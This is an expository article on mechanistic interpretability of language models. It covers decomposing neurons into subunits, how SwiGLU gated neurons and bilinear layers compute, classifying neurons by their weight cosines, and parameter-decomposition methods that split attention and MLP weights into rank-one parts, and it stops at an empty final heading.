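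Choosing one division of a neuron over another requires separate evidence. *DUNE* reports a control that splits each neuron's weights into random groups. The random subunits had a coherence of 35.7, about the same as the original neurons' 36.2, and a prediction score of 13.4. Subunits found by clustering contributions had a coherence of 64.9 and a prediction score of 34.1. Having more units was therefore not enough to improve coherence, and the pattern of contributions carries information about which inputs belong together.

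Interventions also suggest that a neuron can reach the same activation from different causes. Setting a subunit to zero is equivalent to fully or partly cutting some of the connections into a neuron and keeping the rest. *DUNE* tries this on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, to remove one object from a description while keeping the others. At settings that removed the object from slightly more than half of the descriptions, interventions on subunits preserved 67% of the other objects, compared with 60% for Matching Pursuit features and 41% for whole neurons. Subunit interventions are still imprecise, since they lose a third of the other objects, but cutting a neuron's "cake" connections clearly has a different effect from switching off the whole neuron.

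The network itself contains only the upstream units, their activations and the weights that connect them to the neuron. Different upstream units drive the neuron on different occasions, whether or not anyone clusters them. The analyst defines "the dog subunit" by summarising many contribution vectors, and a coarser setting or another dataset would change its boundary. In the example, the boundary is easy to draw because fur and strings never overlap. With 3,072 upstream units, many of which contribute a little to everything, the method has to divide many shared weights by rule.

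The neuron adds the subunits' values before applying any nonlinearity, so the subunits are not an inner stage of computation either. Applying a rectifier to each subunit before adding can change the output. For the upstream activations (1, 0, 0), the subunits give 1.5 and −0.5, which add to 1, the original neuron's output. Rectifying first turns −0.5 into 0, so the sum is 1.5. A unit that rectifies first is a different unit, with two nonlinear branches like those of the exclusive-or unit, and putting it into the network would change the network's behaviour.

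In the language models, the units that *DUNE* splits have no activation function. They are the numbers a layer adds to the residual stream, so their parts remain terms in a sum after leaving the layer.

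## Gated neurons that multiply two readings into one number

The gated neurons of many current language models take two weighted sums of their inputs instead of one. As Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) note in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all use a variant called SwiGLU. A SwiGLU neuron computes

g = w_gate·x

u = w_in·x

a = Swish(g)·u

Here x is the residual stream at the current position, rescaled to a standard size, and w_gate and w_in are two lists of weights. The layer then adds a·w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is a third list. Since w_out is the same for every input, the neuron's output depends on the input only through a.

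The function Swish is

Swish(z) = z·σ(z), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The logistic function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For large positive z, σ(z) is close to 1, so Swish(z) is close to z. For very negative z, σ(z) is so close to 0 that Swish(z) is also close to 0. In between, Swish dips below zero, to a minimum of −0.278 at about z = −1.28. The Gemma models instead use GELU, which has a similar shape.

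The gate is open when g is positive and closed otherwise. Together with the sign of u, this gives four cases:

| g | u | a | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | adds w_out |
| 2 | −1 | −1.76 | subtracts w_out |
| −2 | 1 | −0.24 | subtracts a little of w_out |
| −2 | −1 | 0.24 | adds a little of w_out |

A neuron with a rectifier can only add its output direction, because its activation is never negative, whereas a gated neuron can add or subtract. Closing the gate shrinks the gated neuron's activation and reverses its sign.

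In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) measured ten gated language models and found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a given token. Much of the output comes from the few gates that are wide open. In two very small SwiGLU models trained by Ge and colleagues, gates were wide open (g above about 0.88) in only 2.7% and 5.0% of cases, but those cases accounted for 49% and 55% of the summed squares of the activations.

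### The same activation under different conditions

Suppose that w_gate responds to signs that a verb comes next, and w_in to signs that the next word is "review". The following three inputs give almost exactly the same activation:

| g | Swish(g) | u | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 × 2 = 1.762 | 1 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.41 | 1.76 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −6.55 | 1.76 |

In the top row, the residual stream points clearly to a verb and moderately to "review". In the middle row, the evidence for a verb is weaker and the evidence for "review" is stronger. In the bottom row, the stream points away from a verb and strongly away from "review". Someone who sees only the 1.76 can't tell which of these conditions held. Any g other than 0 can produce 1.76 if u equals 1.76/Swish(g). When the gate is closed, though, u must have a magnitude of at least 6.3, because Swish never goes below −0.278.

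The gated neuron has a real inner stage, because it applies a nonlinear function to g and multiplies the result by u before producing an output. By the wiring rule, g, Swish(g) and u are all internal, since they feed only into the product. Researchers can also intervene on each one separately. For example, fixing the gate's factor at 1 would change the three activations to 1, 2.41 and −6.55.

An ordinary neuron has nothing comparable. Its nonlinearity comes last, with no second quantity left to combine it with.

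A gated neuron can sometimes be rewritten as an ordinary neuron with an unusual activation function, like the exclusive-or unit that equals |x1 − x2|. If w_gate and w_in are both (1, −1), for example, g and u are the same sum z, so the gated neuron is equivalent to an ordinary one with the activation function z²σ(z). It outputs 0.73 for the input (1, 0), 0.27 for (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a threshold of 0.1 gives exclusive-or.

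This rewriting fails when w_gate and w_in point along different lines. An ordinary neuron's activation can't change when the input moves at right angles to its weights, whatever the activation function. The gated neuron responds to two directions, and moving the input along either one generally changes the product, so no unit with a single weighted sum can reproduce its behavior.

The inner stage has only one nonlinear function and one multiplication, but it changes what a layer can compute efficiently. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) analyses gated neurons that use a rectifier in place of Swish. Each contributes a piece of a quadratic curve to the layer's output, while an ordinary rectifier neuron contributes a piece of a straight line. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the approximation error to an eighth for the gated layer and to a quarter for the ordinary one. It is less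 clear whether this is why gated models perform better. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute the advantage mainly to faster training and find that gating does little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

### Classifying neurons by their weights

Since a conceals g and u, one can look instead at what the neuron is built to respond to. Gerstner and Schütze did this for every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, without running any text through them. They compared the directions of the three weight vectors by their cosines:

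cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The classification treats any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero.

It depends mainly on two comparisons, between w_in and w_out and between w_gate and w_out. For the second, only the size of the cosine matters. Reversing both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel in Swish(g)·u·w_out, but it flips the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out. That leaves six classes, shown here with the counts for OLMo-7B:

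| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | near zero | above 0.5 | 23,942 | 6.8% |
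| Orthogonal output | near zero | below 0.5 | 192,377 | 54.6% |

(The counts include what Gerstner and Schütze call atypical members, in which the cosine between w_gate and w_in does not fit the pattern of the other two.)

An enrichment neuron responds to a direction and adds more of it. If all three vectors point towards "review", the neuron strengthens an existing prediction of "review". A depletion neuron weakens such a prediction. In the conditional classes, w_gate points in a different direction, for example towards "a verb comes next", and the neuron strengthens or weakens "review" only when that condition holds.

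In a proportional change neuron, w_gate and w_out share the "review" direction, and w_in responds to the verb. When "review" is present, the neuron adds to the "review" component if a verb is likely and subtracts from it if not. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unlike both of the directions it responds to.

The mix of classes changes with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons write along a direction they respond to, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The last layers have fewer such neurons, and more of them belong to the depletion and proportional change classes.

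The median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end in all 12 models. Individual models differ in other ways. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. The next layers have almost none, and then more appear in the middle layers. In OLMo-1B, 17% of the neurons in the tenth of 16 layers are conditional depletion neurons.

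Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier layers add information related to what is already in the stream (for example, Dublin when Ireland is present) and that the later layers remove what is not needed to predict the next word. The cosines fit this account, but Gerstner and Schütze did not test it by switching neurons off. It may also not hold outside gated models, since earlier work on GPT-2, which has ordinary neurons, found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers.

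### Double checking

In most neurons, w_gate and w_in are close to perpendicular, but they can still respond to related things. When Gerstner and Schütze looked up the words most similar to each vector, the two lists often concerned the same idea, a pattern they call double checking.

It is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 with each other, and each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). If a word's direction is (1, 1), both perpendicular vectors respond to it.

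This makes the neuron more selective. If w_gate and w_in are both (1, 0), the neuron can activate strongly for any input with a positive first coordinate, which is half of the plane. If w_in is (0, 1) instead, a strong positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive, which limits it to a quarter of the plane. Two negative coordinates also give a positive activation, but the closed gate keeps it weak.

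One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "there". Both of its input vectors respond to words such as "here", though their cosine is only −0.03, and its strongest activation came after "here or". Because the activation a is the product of the two readings, it doesn't show whether both were moderate or one was weak and the other strong.

However, the low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce nearly perpendicular input vectors. In OLMo-7B these vectors have 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The evidence for double checking therefore comes from the word lists, which Gerstner and Schütze examined for only a few dozen neurons. They had chosen some of these neurons because they expected them to be easy to interpret.

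### What the weights add to a record of activations

Computing all the cosines from the weights took less than a minute per model, while finding the strongest activations of the OLMo-7B neurons in a sample of 20 million tokens took about 25 hours on one graphics processor. The cosines also cover every neuron, whereas an earlier scheme based on output weights assigned a role to fewer than 1% of the neurons in OLMo-7B.

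Most importantly, weights don't depend on a choice of texts. A direction in w_gate exists even if no text in the sample activates it, whereas clustering contributions can't find a cause that is missing from the probing data. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses the weights to split a single w_gate into several "channels", each with its own set of related words. In one Gemma neuron, these included a channel for time expressions, one for negation and one for programming user interfaces. Each channel was tested on 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 neutral ones, all written by a second language model. The first group produced reliably higher peak activations for the channels shown as examples, but these are channels that passed the test, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

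Classifying neurons by their cosines is least informative when the cosines are intermediate, as they often are. In OLMo-7B, the enrichment neuron that Gerstner and Schütze studied in detail has a cosine of 0.505 between w_gate and w_out, and the conditional enrichment neuron has 0.412. Yet both promote a word that is already likely, "review" for the first and "well" for the second. A conditional depletion neuron has an absolute cosine of 0.499, so a change of 0.001 would have put it in a different class.

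"Orthogonal output" is a particularly loose label. It includes the neuron that promotes "there", although the cosine between that neuron's w_gate and w_out has an absolute value of 0.41, about 26 times the typical value for random directions. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons around zero, and many neurons with this label belong to clusters that lean towards enrichment or depletion. Plotting the cosines avoids the arbitrary threshold but loses the simple labels.

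Even when a neuron's class is clear, a cosine of 0.6 or 0.7 means that part of w_out lies outside the direction the neuron responds to. That part may carry the new information, such as the step from Ireland to Dublin. The cosine shows how large the part is, but interpreting it requires a further comparison with words or texts.

The other difficulty is that the labels assume an open gate. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B has weights that should reduce the prediction "again" when that prediction is present. On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, g was slightly negative and u was positive, so the activation was negative and the neuron subtracted w_out. Because w_out points away from "again", this made "again" more likely, the opposite of what the label suggests.

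Dam and Gopalakrishnan show that such reversals can make a layer shrink its input on balance, even when most of its neurons have the sign of an enrichment neuron. They count a neuron as having this sign if its w_in and w_out have a positive inner product, however small, which is looser than the 0.5 threshold. By this count, between 53% and 91% of neurons in the middle layers of their ten models qualify. When its gate is closed, such a neuron subtracts a small amount of the direction it responds to. With most gates closed, the layer as a whole reduces an average direction in the residual stream by 15% to 46%, although it amplifies a fifth to a third of individual directions.

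To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The reduction almost disappeared. The model's prediction loss (lower is better) ended at 2.89, compared with 2.72 for a copy that kept the negative part during the same extra training. The trained model therefore relied on its closed gates. In much smaller models trained from scratch, leaving out the negative part made no detectable difference to the loss, so a network that never had it may not need it.

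Both g and u depend on the input, so the weights alone don't determine which row of the sign table applies to a given text, and both numbers have to be recorded. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of g and u, because the neuron can behave quite differently in the four cases. Combining these records with the weights shows which conditions held and what each one is about.

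### Leaving out the nonlinearity

Swish is also what prevents a simple algebraic account of the whole layer. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that leaving it out would make layers easier to interpret, a proposal that *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) took up. The result is a bilinear neuron, whose activation is the plain product

a = g·u = (w_gate·x)(w_in·x) = xᵀBx, with B = w_gate w_inᵀ

The entry of B in row i and column j is the i-th weight of w_gate times the j-th weight of w_in. This entry is the coefficient on the product of inputs x_i and x_j, so B lists how strongly each pair of inputs interacts.

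Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, simplify this further. Since x_i·x_j equals x_j·x_i, only the average of the two matching entries matters, and one can replace B with the symmetric matrix S = ½(B + Bᵀ). Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors v_i, directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, each by a factor λ_i called its eigenvalue. In terms of these,

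a = xᵀSx = Σ λ_i (v_i·x)²

For a single neuron, at most two of these terms are nonzero. Take w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1), so that a = x1·x2. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives

x1·x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)²

For the inputs 3 and 2, this is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. For 3 and 0, it is 2.25 − 2.25 = 0. The two squares cancel when only one input is present, so the neuron responds only when both are present.

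Strictly speaking, a bilinear neuron has no inner stage, because g and u are plain weighted sums and their product is the only nonlinear step. The formula with two squares, which seems to give the neuron two nonlinear branches, is another description of the same function. The neuron still discards detail about g and u, since an activation of 6 could come from 2·3, 1·6 or (−2)·(−3).

The algebra is more useful for a whole layer. To find what makes the layer write in a direction d, one adds up its neurons' matrices S, each multiplied by that neuron's d·w_out. The sum is also symmetric, and its eigenvectors account exactly for the layer's output in that direction on every input.

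Pearce and colleagues first applied this to small networks that classify handwritten digits. Only a few eigenvalues per digit were large. Two of the main eigenvectors for the digit 5 matched its top stroke in different positions, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In another test, a bilinear network learned to label images by their similarity to a hidden target image or to its negative. The decomposition had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target. Earlier researchers had worked out the labeling rule from an ordinary network, but they needed the training images and a hint.

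Pearce and colleagues also found a small circuit in a language model trained on simple stories. When the stream favours words such as "bad" and the current word is "not", one layer pushes the prediction towards words such as "good". Two eigenvectors dominate this output, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. These are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as expected for the product of two perpendicular readings, like the example above. Sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, while sentiment together with negation activates mainly the positive one. The two eigenvectors give only a rough approximation, which has a correlation of 0.66 with the output's actual strength when it is active. Pearce and colleagues also say that they picked this example by hand.

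Bilinear layers seem to reduce performance only slightly. In the small story model, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same amount of data, and almost identical after the same training time. Further training can also convert an existing model to bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues replaced Swish(z) with z·σ(βz) in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and lowered β from 1 to 0 as they trained it further. At β = 0, the gate's factor is z/2, so the layer is bilinear. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary further training, and the gap was still shrinking.

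The decomposition is no longer exact for models that keep Swish, so these results do not carry over to them directly. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) works around this with a new gate function that keeps the eigenvectors close to the bilinear ones. In small image classifiers, the most important eigenvectors had cosines of at least 0.95 with their bilinear counterparts. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) instead replaces layers with polynomials, to which the same kind of decomposition applies.

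Even for a truly bilinear model, someone has to choose the direction d. This is easy in a one-layer network, where each digit or word has its own output direction. For the middle of a deep model, Pearce and colleagues took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, which makes the analysis depend on a dataset again. How simple the layer looked varied with the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation between its features and their two-eigenvector approximations from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder became only slightly more accurate. The eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, so if a layer combines many overlapping concepts, individual eigenvectors may not correspond to any of them.

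## Attention heads and weight matrices that hold several computations

An attention head does two things and has separate weights for each. Its query and key weights determine how much it reads from each earlier position, and its value and output weights determine what it copies from there. If x_i is the residual stream at the current position and x_j the stream at an earlier one, the head computes

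score_ij = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j)

weight_ij = exp(score_ij) / Σ_m exp(score_im)

output_i = Σ_j weight_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The vector W_Q x_i is the query and W_K x_j is the key. The middle line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. (Most models also divide the scores by a constant, and many adjust them for the distance between the two positions.)

Suppose that queries and keys have two coordinates, one for pronouns and one for names, and that the query at the current word is (2, 2). In one text, an earlier "she" has the key (2, 0), so the score is 2·2 + 2·0 = 4. In another text, "Mary" stands in the same place with the key (0, 2), and the score is 2·0 + 2·2 = 4. If the only other position has a score of 0, softmax gives "she" or "Mary" a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 0.982. If the value weights respond only to whether the word refers to a woman,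 the head copies the same thing both times. Its output shows that the text mentioned a woman, but not whether a pronoun or a name caused the match. The attention weights don't show this either, because they are the same in both texts.

Like a gated neuron, the head has an inner stage, because it applies softmax, which is nonlinear, and then multiplies the result by the values before producing its output. The two ways of reaching 4 are different causes of the same number, not separate stages, because the head adds the two terms before it applies softmax. In the same way, the dog and the violin gave an ordinary neuron the same pre-activation.

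In this example, the cause of the score is easy to see because each coordinate stands for one feature. In a trained model, a feature is usually spread over many coordinates, and each coordinate helps represent many features. Finding which match produced a score therefore requires working out which features the query and key weights compare.

### Dividing a weight matrix into parts

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for finding such structure in the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

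W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It multiplies the vector u_c by the number v_c·x, where x is the input, so it reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c. If x has no component along v_c, the term outputs zero.

A matrix can be split into a sum of parts in many ways. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix that copies its input unchanged can be split into a part that reads and writes (1, 0) and a part that reads and writes (0, 1). It can also be split into parts that read and write (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split needs one part per input, while the second needs both parts for each input. (With the input (1, 0), the part for (1, 1)/√2 alone would give (0.5, 0.5).) If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second split would be the one that needs only one part per input. The weights are the same for both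 splits, so the method has to use the data too to choose between them.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for a decomposition. Faithfulness to the parameters means that the parts add up to the original weights. Minimality means that as few parts as possible matter on any one input. Mechanistic faithfulness means that switching off any combination of the parts that do not matter, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Simplicity means that each part contains as little machinery as possible. Without this last requirement, the entire network could be treated as a single part.

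Without the requirement of mechanistic faithfulness, a decomposition could be a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works. It could have a separate part for every training input, chosen so that this part alone gives the right output, plus one more part that brings the total to the original weights. The parts would add up correctly, and each input would need only one of them. Mechanistic faithfulness excludes this decomposition because the parts for other inputs are supposed to be irrelevant to the current one, yet switching them on would ruin its output. It also means that two parts that cancel each other both count as important if removing either one alone changes the output, even though removing both does not.

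### From attribution to adversarial ablation

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) summarises the early versions of parameter decomposition. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) divided a network into components, estimated how much each one affected the output, and kept only the most influential ones active. Each component needed as much memory as the whole network, and the user had to choose in advance how many to keep active. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) replaced the components with rank-one parts and used a learned estimate of importance instead of a fixed number.

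That estimate comes from an auxiliary network, which assigns each part an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. During training, SPD multiplies each part by a number m between g and 1 and compares the resulting predictions with the original ones. A part with g = 1 therefore stays fully on, while a part with g = 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on, and the predictions should stay the same. There are far too many combinations to test, so SPD draws the m values at random.

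Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers. The original importance network treated each position separately, so in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" it might have to assign the same importance to both uses of "bank". They added a small attention step that takes the other words into account.

The decomposition was tested on a tiny transformer with two layers and one head per layer. The model had learned to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and repeat the token after it. The decomposition recovered the expected two-step mechanism. Each query and key matrix needed only one part, while the second layer's value matrix used 11, about five at a time. Matching was simple in this model, but the head had to copy the identity of one of 128 possible tokens.

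Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT2-small on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Of the 96 parts in use, two in the first layer of neurons were specific to Bryant's name and one was specific to "Woods". Suppressing these parts made the model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on other facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when the prompt asked for golf's most famous athlete.

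Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD's random tests were too lenient for language models. Random choices of m rarely hit the most damaging combinations, and a search could find ones that made the predictions worse than random choices did. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds such a search to training. An optimiser adjusts the m values within the allowed range to make the predictions as bad as possible, and the parts and importances then have to change until the predictions remain good with those values.

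VPD also fixes a case in which the simplicity criterion fails to separate unrelated computations. One rank-one part can serve two such computations, for example one when v_c·x is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. If the two never occur together, counting active parts doesn't favor separating them, because one part active at eight positions gives the same count as two parts active at four positions each. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses n, roughly n·log₂(1 + n). The penalty is then about 25.4 for the single part (8·log₂ 9) and about 18.6 in total for the two separate parts (2·4·log₂ 5).

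### A language model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and neuron matrices into up to 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were used across the data, with an average of 205 at each position.

The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of the original training computation that the model had used when it reached the same loss as the parts.

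| Version of the model | Prediction loss | Equivalent training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100 |
| All parts on | 2.72 | 82 |
| Less important parts scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27 |
| Only parts with nonzero importance on | 2.94 | 12 |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 matters because most of a language model's training goes into lowering the loss by the last few tenths. By this measure, a description that lists only the important parts captures only the performance of a much less trained model.

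When each method was trained on its usual objective, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders, the main alternative, for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when all methods were trained and tested on matched objectives, although the transcoders did poorly on tests that differed from their training.

Extra capacity also affected the methods differently. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). As transcoder dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to about 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion. With *DUNE*, the analyst's settings determined how many subunits a neuron had. VPD's stable count is evidence that the network itself limits how finely one can divide it, at least under these four demands.

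Bushnaq and colleagues compared how coherent the parts were by giving a language model several texts that activated a part and one that did not, and asking it to find the odd one out. VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, and better than features from transcoders trained on the decomposed model's final output. These scores required ignoring importances below 0.1, which barely changed that model's accuracy.

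### Computations spread over several heads

The query matrix of a layer stacks the query weights of all its heads. A rank-one part of this matrix therefore has a single reading direction v, but its writing direction u has a separate section for each head. In the second layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, every query and key part had weight in more than one head's section.

The parts make it possible to divide each attention score into its causes. For a given head, let c run over the query parts and d over the key parts. Leaving out the small remainder that the parts miss,

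score_ij = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c·x_i)(u_c·u_d)(v_d·x_j)

The first factor is what the query part reads at the current position, and the last is what the key part reads at the earlier one. The middle factor is how strongly this head matches the two, and in this model it also depends on the distance between the positions. The second layer has 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, so each score is a sum of up to 720 terms, and separating those terms distinguishes a score of 4 + 0 from a score of 0 + 4.

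One pair of parts accounts for attention to the immediately preceding words. Its query part was important at 96.7% of positions and its key part at 99.8%, and the two match most strongly at short distances. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect. Five of the six heads seem to contribute to this attention to some degree.

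The head most involved, H1, gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous word.

Part of the remaining attention goes to punctuation, line breaks and common connecting words. This comes from the same query part matching a second key part, which was important on 16% of tokens. Almost every head also contains this second match, but at different distances. Some heads use it to attend to a comma a few words back, and one uses it to attend to line breaks and full stops much further away.

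A more selective example involves linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". One query part responds to most of them, but usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came before, because the key parts it matches respond to those words. One key part responds to "it", so the query and key parts together detect "it" followed by a linking verb. Another key part responds most strongly to "there", and also to "here" and "it". Both matches occur mainly in one head, with a smaller contribution from another.

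This is close to the invented example of "she" and "Mary". After "it", both key parts can add to the same score, while after "there", mainly one of them does. The same four value parts are most likely to be active alongside each key part, so the head copies similar content in both cases, though a fifth value part accompanies only the "there" part. The detector is also crude, since a verb late in a text can match an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

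An attention head can hold several computations, each of which may be spread across other heads. H1 contains one match for recent words and another for punctuation, but both also exist in other heads, so switching off H1 would disrupt them without removing either. To find out why a word received attention, it may therefore be better to study a pair of query and key parts than a whole head.

Some of the evidence that computations are spread across heads is weaker than the rest. VPD is biased by design toward parts that span heads, because two heads that read the same direction can share one part, while separate parts would count twice. Six heads that each perform a similar match would therefore look much like one match spread over six heads. What the heads copy helps somewhat to distinguish the two cases. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads involved in attention to recent words read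 and write largely different directions through their value and output weights, with overlaps close to chance. This weakly suggests that the heads use a shared match to carry different information.

Heads are still real units in one respect, because each applies its own softmax. A match therefore competes for a total weight of 1 only with other matches in the same head. A strong match for the previous word can suppress a match for punctuation in that head without affecting matches for punctuation in other heads.

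### Tracing and editing predictions

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts needed for this prediction and, without adversarial testing, found six, which form two simple routes. One carries the information that "princess" is female forward to "lost". The other responds to the verb and favours a pronoun. The parts that direct attention to "princess" are active almost everywhere, so only the copied content is specific to gender.

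The six parts alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when an adversary could switch the supposedly irrelevant parts on and off, the probability fell below 0.0005. Adding adversarial testing to the search expanded the list to 150 parts and raised the worst-case probability to 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the word, but they leave out most of what the model does, including whatever suppresses competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier work on circuits in networks has the same problem.

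Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. One part in the third layer responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but not to colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model completes emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) to do the same. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby words less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The manual edit needed no training examples of its own, but they chose the task because the model had parts dedicated to emoticons.

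### Decomposing only what one needs

Fully decomposing a model takes a lot of compute, and many questions concern only a small part of what the model does. Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. Training on those inputs alone would leave the parts' behavior on other text unconstrained, so the method also trains on general text, where one large remainder per matrix handles everything the parts do not. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove this remainder, so the parts must account for the model's computation without it.

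Extracting the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the language for styling web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 parts. A model made only of these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 (a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, which is zero when they are the same). On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2.

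The next experiment used a 12-layer model and two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method found 248 parts. Removing the parts specific to one line stopped the model from producing that line's ending and barely changed its output on other text. Swapping the writing directions within two pairs of parts made the model write "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np" instead. One of these pairs was in the value matrix of an attention layer, so editing it changed what the layer copied but not which tokens it attended to.

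The swap is a stronger test than removal, since training never rewards parts for being interchangeable. Decomposing the same two lines without general text gave parts that reproduced the lines correctly, but removing those parts damaged the model's output on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised sequences are an easy target, and they expect broader knowledge to be harder to edit.

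*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) takes a different approach to larger models. Its method, activation-grounded decomposition, ties each part of a weight matrix to one feature of the model's activations, and the part is on only when that feature is active. The parts have to reproduce the matrix's own output, whereas VPD evaluates parts by the model's final predictions. Using the matrix's output gives a more direct training signal in deep models.

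Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models and had a language model look for the odd one out among five texts. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-grounded | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with the local training signal | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

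They also removed parts to change one chosen feature. On Qwen-3-8B, activation-grounded parts were 6.7 times as precise as randomly chosen ones, while VPD's parts were no better than random.

These results count against VPD on larger models, but they don't show that activation-grounded parts are closer to the network's own mechanisms. The odd-one-out test measures whether a part responds to similar texts, not whether it is mechanistically faithful. The new method also doesn't require that the parts add up to the matrix or that irrelevant parts can be switched on in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried VPD's objectives for these two properties but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. They also applied VPD to single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the whole model at once.

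Their study of attention in GPT-2 small bears more directly on what a head contains. It covers all 72 weight matrices and a well-known task in which a sentence mentions two people, repeats one name and should end with the other. In one head, a query part for names and a key part for words that follow names together produce much of the attention pattern, and removing the pair suppresses it. A later head receives information about the repeated name from two earlier heads, one that detects duplicates and one that continues repeated sequences. The same value parts in the later head read both signals. The known heads contained recognisable mechanisms, so a head is sometimes a reasonable first unit of analysis, even if its parts give a more detailed account.

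### Cost, accuracy and uniqueness

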